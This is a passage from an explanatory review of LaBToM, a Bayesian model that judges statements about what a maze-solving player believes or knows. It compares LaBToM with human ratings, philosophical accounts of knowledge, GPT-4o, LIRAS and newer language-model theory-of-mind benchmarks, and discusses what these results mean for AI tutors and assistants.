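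A third difference is that LaBToM works out everything that follows from what the player believes, whereas people sometimes miss implications that take several steps. For example, a player might know that three boxes contain two keys, with at most one in each, and find box 1 empty. The other two boxes must then each contain a key, so it is false that the player thinks box 2 might be empty. A participant who doesn't stop to count could easily find that statement plausible. The model correctly rejects it, so its answer would be a poor prediction of that participant's judgment.

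LaBToM also matches the ratings much better on claims about what the player knows now than on claims about what the player knew at the start. The correlation is 0.89 for current knowledge but only 0.31 for initial knowledge, where Ying and colleagues report that both ablations do about as well. These figures must rest on few sentences, because the whole collection has only 17 knowledge claims about current beliefs and 20 about initial ones, but the gap is still wide enough to need explaining.

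### Guessing right and knowing

In LaBToM, a player knows something if they believe it and it is true. Suppose a player walks straight to box 2 and finds a red key. The walk is good evidence that the player expected to find one there, and the key was there, so the model counts this as knowledge. It would therefore give a low score to a sentence that one participant wrote about a player's initial beliefs: "The player did not know if box 2 contained a red key." People tend to think the player did not know, however good the guess was, because the player had not looked in the box.

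Claims about current knowledge rarely cause this problem, presumably because most concern boxes the player has already opened. A player who has seen that a box is empty has a true belief and a strong reason for it.

Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, described a definition of knowledge that many philosophers had accepted in some form: a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. LaBToM's definition leaves out justification. Gettier argued that even all three conditions are not enough, because a justified belief can be true by luck.

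Psychologists have tested both ideas on people without philosophical training. In *The folk conception of knowledge*, Starmans and Friedman (2012) gave participants a story in which Peter leaves his watch on a table and takes a shower. A burglar steals the watch and puts an identical one in its place. Peter's belief that there is a watch on the table is still true, and he has a good reason for it, but the reason has nothing to do with the watch now there. Even so, 72% of participants said he "really knows" there is a watch on the table. When the burglar left a dollar bill instead of a watch, 11% said so.

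Another of their experiments is more relevant to the problem with LaBToM. Jane puts a $20 bill in the cash register of her bookstore and goes to make coffee. While she is away, an employee swaps it for a newer $20 bill, so she is still right that there is one in the register. In one version, she has locked the register and been gone a few minutes, and 70% of participants said she knew a $20 bill was there. In the other, she has left it open for half an hour, and only 25% said so. Her belief is true in both versions, but she has much less reason to be confident in the second. LaBToM's definition can reflect that difference only through its effect on how sure she is.

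The philosopher Crispin Sartwell has argued that knowledge is just true belief and doesn't require a good reason. This is close to LaBToM's definition, and some experimental evidence supports his view. In *Experimental Evidence that Knowledge Entails Justification*, Nolte, Rose and Turri describe a study by Sackris and Beebe about a man called Sunil. During a delusion, "demons" tell Sunil who the US secretary of state is, and they happen to be right. When asked whether Sunil knew, participants answered 4.85 on average on a seven-point scale, slightly on the side of saying that he did.

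Nolte and colleagues suspected that people were answering from the character's point of view. In their story, Andy feels that his daughter must be innocent of a crime despite strong evidence against her, and he is right. On a six-point scale, participants tended to agree that Andy knew she was innocent (4.60) but not that the evidence justified his belief (2.77). When another group had to choose between saying that Andy "actually does know" and that he "only thinks he knows", only 25% said that he knew. The second option may have encouraged people to deny knowledge by giving them a sympathetic way to do so. But if Nolte and colleagues are right, people use the word "know" more readily when they don't have that option.

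Participants in the puzzle experiment instead rated sentences on an ordinary scale, and were still reluctant to say that a player knew what was in a box without looking inside. This makes the mismatch harder to attribute to how the researchers asked the question.

Another possible explanation is that people expect someone who knows a thing to be very sure of it. They may have thought the player who walked straight to box 2 was following a hunch. LaBToM cannot represent a strong hunch at the start of a game, because with three particles any player who counts as believing something is already certain of it. If a version with more particles still overestimated what players know, the obvious next step would be to count a player as knowing what is in the box only if they have seen it or have seen enough to work it out. The model already records what the player has seen.

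## What does this work offer AI systems that need to know what people believe?

To help someone who is about to search the wrong box for a key, an assistant has to notice the mistake, which requires tracking both where the key is and where the person thinks it is. Tan makes this practical case for the belief models in the 2024 *Research Statement*, arguing that they show how to build AI that reliably tracks people's beliefs and "how they may come apart from reality". Tan says that systems such as intelligent tutors need this ability to assist or correct people who are ignorant or misinformed, and that even the largest language models lacked it at the time.

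An explicit model suits these systems because it stores the facts and the person's beliefs separately. With LaBToM, a developer can look up what the player probably thinks is in box 1, compare it with what is there, and see which moves led to the inference. A language model may also identify the player's belief correctly, but its developers have no such record to check.

In *Scaling a Rational Approach to Cooperative Intelligence*, a 2025 grant proposal, Tan plans to build assistants that ask targeted questions and tell users things they may not know. Most of the evidence in the proposal is about people's goals, not their beliefs. For example, Tan and Ying's assistant CLIPS infers what a person wants from their actions and ambiguous instructions. Tan presented the wider approach again in February 2026 in *Engineering Rational Cooperative AI via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*,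 a talk in a seminar series on AI with quantitative safety guarantees.

### How language models did in 2024

Tan's remark about language models cites FANToM, a 2023 benchmark that tests whether a model can keep track of who knows what in a conversation. The LaBToM study also compared LaBToM with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o did best when the researchers gave it images of the maze, a written narrative of the player's moves and a sample of human ratings. Its ratings then correlated with people's at 0.52, compared with 0.76 for LaBToM. The best Gemini setup reached 0.23.

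GPT-4o scored 0.59 on current beliefs, about the same as the ablation that cannot plan (0.58). It scored 0.41 on initial beliefs, well above that ablation's 0.07, which might suggest that GPT-4o can account for why players make detours. It also gave high ratings to many claims that people found implausible.

The test that compares a sentence's score in its own scenario with its score in others gives the opposite result. GPT-4o scored 59% of sentences about current beliefs and 38% of those about initial beliefs higher in their own scenario, both slightly below the ablation's figures. A model can reach a fair correlation by learning which kinds of sentence raters tend to score highly, but that doesn't help when the sentence stays the same and only the player's route changes. Ties count as failures, though, so a model that often gives round numbers would also do badly.

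*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) reports a similar weakness. In its test, a character stands next to a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket, and has beliefs about which fruit each contains. The experiment varies the character's beliefs, the character's desires and the effort needed to reach each container, to test whether GPT-4o's predictions combine them as a rational planner would.

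The 2024 comparison was uneven. The researchers gave LaBToM a planner and a symbolic description of the maze, including its rules and what the boxes might contain. They also fitted LaBToM's thresholds to the same ratings they scored it on, while GPT-4o saw only a sample of ratings. LaBToM still stayed well ahead even with the worst thresholds.

The symbolic maze is a more serious advantage. As a partial check, the researchers gave GPT-4o the symbolic state too, and its correlation fell to 0.32 on current beliefs and 0.20 on initial ones, so misread images were probably not its main problem. But GPT-4o still had to work out the best route for each possible arrangement of keys without a planner, and it may have handled the symbolic notation less well than ordinary prose.

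### Letting a language model write the world model

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), with Tan as one of three senior authors, use a language model for much of this preparation in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*. Their system, LIRAS, receives the same instructions and images as the human participants. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a lightweight model that can read images, turns the instructions into a description of the environment in the Planning Domain Definition Language. The description lists the types of object, the facts that can be true of them, and what each action changes.

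The language model then describes the agent's possible goals and beliefs, what the agent can see, and which costs or rewards are unknown. If the agent can see everything, LIRAS leaves beliefs out because they would always match the facts. Gemini also reads each frame of the animation one grid cell at a time, and a program works out which action leads from each frame to the next. LIRAS then uses Bayesian inverse planning to calculate how probable each combination of mental states is.

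The tests included the food-truck animations from Baker and colleagues' study and a task in which people watched an astronaut cross alien terrain, then judged how hard each kind of ground was to walk on and how much the astronaut valued the packages along the way. The tests also included five versions of Doors, Keys, and Gems, in which people judged only the goal. The table gives correlations with average human judgments for LIRAS, for OpenAI's reasoning model o3, and for an ablation of LIRAS.

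| Task | What people judged | LIRAS | o3 | LIRAS without Bayesian inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks | Beliefs | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Food trucks | Desires | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Astronaut | Rewards | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Astronaut | Costs | 0.75 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| Gems, usual rules | Goal | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Gems, two keys per door | Goal | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Gems, reusable keys | Goal | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
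| Gems, keys open doors of another colour | Goal | 0.74 | 0.79 | −0.11 |
| Gems, two players | Goal | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.53 |

In the ablation, Gemini writes the same symbolic descriptions but then answers the questions itself. Only the inference differs, so this is a cleaner comparison than the one with GPT-4o. The fall from 0.80 to 0.03 on beliefs shows that this small model could describe the situation well enough but could not reason from the description to what the student expected. A stronger model may not need the same help, since o3 was about as good as LIRAS on four of the five gem tasks without any symbolic description.

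The exception is the version with reusable keys. In one maze, a player walks past nearer blue keys towards one at the top right. Under the usual rules, people think the player probably wants gem B, because a player who wanted any other gem would have taken a nearer key. When keys are reusable, the top-right key opens both blue doors on the way to gem A, so people think A and B are about equally likely. LIRAS makes the same adjustment. o3 does the reverse, rating A and B about equally likely under the usual rules and favouring B when keys are reusable.

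LIRAS scored 0.80 on the food-truck beliefs, about the same as the 0.78 from a model that Baker and colleagues built by hand. A language model can therefore do much of an expert's work in building a model for a setting like this. The result is weaker evidence that planning is necessary, because Baker and colleagues' motion-cue model did about as well on beliefs.

LIRAS also had a lot of help. The prompt explained how to write code for the inference program and included a worked example from a toy domain. The researchers added the permitted actions and the grid size to the instructions, and had Gemini try again whenever its code failed to run. Ying and colleagues note that the system works only in discrete settings and relies on explicit rules that a human would take for granted, such as that people cannot walk through buildings.

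LIRAS was not used to judge sentences about beliefs. In the food-truck task, people rate a few fixed possibilities, none of which use words such as "might" and "knows". LaBToM and LIRAS look compatible, because LaBToM's formulas need only the facts and the probabilities an agent assigns them, and LIRAS can infer those probabilities. But a combined system would be subject to mistakes in both translating the sentence and describing the world, and the LIRAS experiments don't show how often both kinds would occur together.

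### What newer models can do

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published results for a newer language model on the LaBToM sentences. The score of 0.52 therefore describes only GPT-4o in 2024, and later models have done well on other theory-of-mind tests.

In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) tested 28 models with a text game. Characters enter and leave a room while others move objects between containers. At the end, one character must say what is in a certain container, and a correct answer earns that character's team a point. Before that, the model can tell a teammate what the container holds, for a half-point deduction, or stay silent with no deduction.

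In a control experiment, Ackerman asked models what a teammate with an outdated belief thought was in the container. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4o were right every time, and Gemini 3 Flash was right 98% of the time. But a model can answer these questions perfectly and still do poorly on the LaBToM sentences, as GPT-4o did. The stories list everything each character witnessed, so a model only has to keep track of it, whereas someone watching a player in a maze has to infer what the player expects from where the player walks.

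Deciding what to do in the game was harder than answering the question. Models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance when they had to act without writing out their reasoning. The best models were nearly perfect when they could reason first. A common error among models that answered immediately was telling a teammate something the teammate already believed. A tutor with the same fault would keep explaining what the student already understands.

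Consistency is another difficulty. *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports a rerun of a 2023 belief-tracking benchmark, using a strict score that counts a scenario only if the model answers every belief question about it correctly. GPT-4 had the best score in 2023, at 12.3. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 score substantially higher, but still below people. Tan's statement that the largest models lack the ability is too strong for models like these, but a system that gives conflicting answers about the same person's beliefs would still be hard to rely on.

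*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also provides some evidence about inference from behaviour. People and models played an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to the player's expectations. Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 earned about as much as people did, and it outperformed them at rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication. Players succeed in these games by anticipating the next move, which is possible without being able to judge a sentence about what the opponent believes.

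### From judging a sentence to helping a person

The LaBToM study measured how closely the model's judgments agreed with those of people who watched the player, whereas an assistant needs to be right about what the player believes. A model that agrees with good observers will usually be right about the player too, but one that reproduced every human misjudgment would correlate perfectly with the observers' judgments and still give the player poor help.

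The normalized likelihood, which starts every statement at even odds, is also the wrong number for deciding whether to speak. Suppose an assistant playing Ackerman's game knows that its teammate is mistaken one time in ten, and sees the teammate do something that is three times as likely if they are mistaken. The normalized likelihood that the teammate is mistaken is 0.75, but the probability is only 0.25. The assistant loses half a point by telling the teammate and gains a point only if the teammate would otherwise have answered wrongly, so speaking loses a quarter of a point on average. An assistant that treated 0.75 as the probability would speak, expecting to gain a quarter of a point. To break even, the evidence would have to be nine times as likely under a mistaken belief. LaBToM can also calculate the ordinary probability, but that requires a realistic estimate of how often people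 are mistaken, which the experiments did not need.

An assistant also has to come up with the statements about belief, which participants wrote in the experiments. A language model could propose candidates for LaBToM to score, but it might omit the mistaken belief that matters. In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) asked models to list what each character in a short story believes. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 61.63 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing and spurious beliefs. That score is uncertain, because the reference lists came mostly from another language model, and scores rose by 14 to 19 points with a different automatic judge. More tellingly, some models answered every question about a story correctly but still listed an absent character as knowing what had happened.

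The number of possible beliefs is a further obstacle. LaBToM goes through every way of dividing three particles among the possible arrangements of keys. A maze with ten boxes, each empty or holding a red or a blue key, has 59,049 arrangements and about 34 trillion possible initial beliefs, not counting the possible goals. For a maze that size, LaBToM would have to sample plausible beliefs instead of going through them all.

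Tan reports success using this strategy to infer goals. A fast procedure proposes likely goals from the person's actions so far, and Bayesian inference then reweights them. The method takes as little as 0.08 seconds per action and matches exact inference over as many as 800 goals. Beliefs are harder to propose, because someone's progress towards a goal gives only indirect evidence of what they expect to find. Tan's grant proposal includes work on compact approximations of beliefs for assistants that plan under uncertainty.

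In conversation, much of the evidence about a person's beliefs comes from what they say. The player in the maze is silent, and LaBToM interprets only what other people say about the player. If the player said "I think it's in box 1", the model would need an estimate of how likely players with different beliefs are to say that, including players who are guessing or being polite. An assistant could also ask people what they believe, but QMDP, the approximation LaBToM uses for the player's planning, would be a poor way to decide when to ask, because it would give no value to an answer.

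Tan's example of a tutor raises a problem that more computing power would not solve. LaBToM's players can be wrong about what is in a box but not about the rules. Suppose the player who walks to the key at the top right wants gem A and wrongly thinks that keys are reusable. An observer who assumes that everyone knows the rules will conclude that the player wants gem B, and will see no mistake to correct. Students often have misconceptions about rules, such as thinking that (*a* + *b*)² expands to *a*² + *b*².

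To detect such a mistake, the observer would need a model of how a person with each misconception would act. LIRAS might be able to write these models, since it already writes different models for different rules. A tutor could have it write the correct rules and several mistaken versions, then check which best explains the student's work. The LIRAS experiments give the observer the rules that apply, so they don't test whether it could discover that a person has misunderstood them.

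Even when an AI system correctly identifies what someone believes, it still has to work out how to help them. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether models can change another agent's beliefs through actions, and finds that models, like people, do better when the belief they have to instil is true. Neither LaBToM nor LIRAS has yet been tested on changing beliefs.
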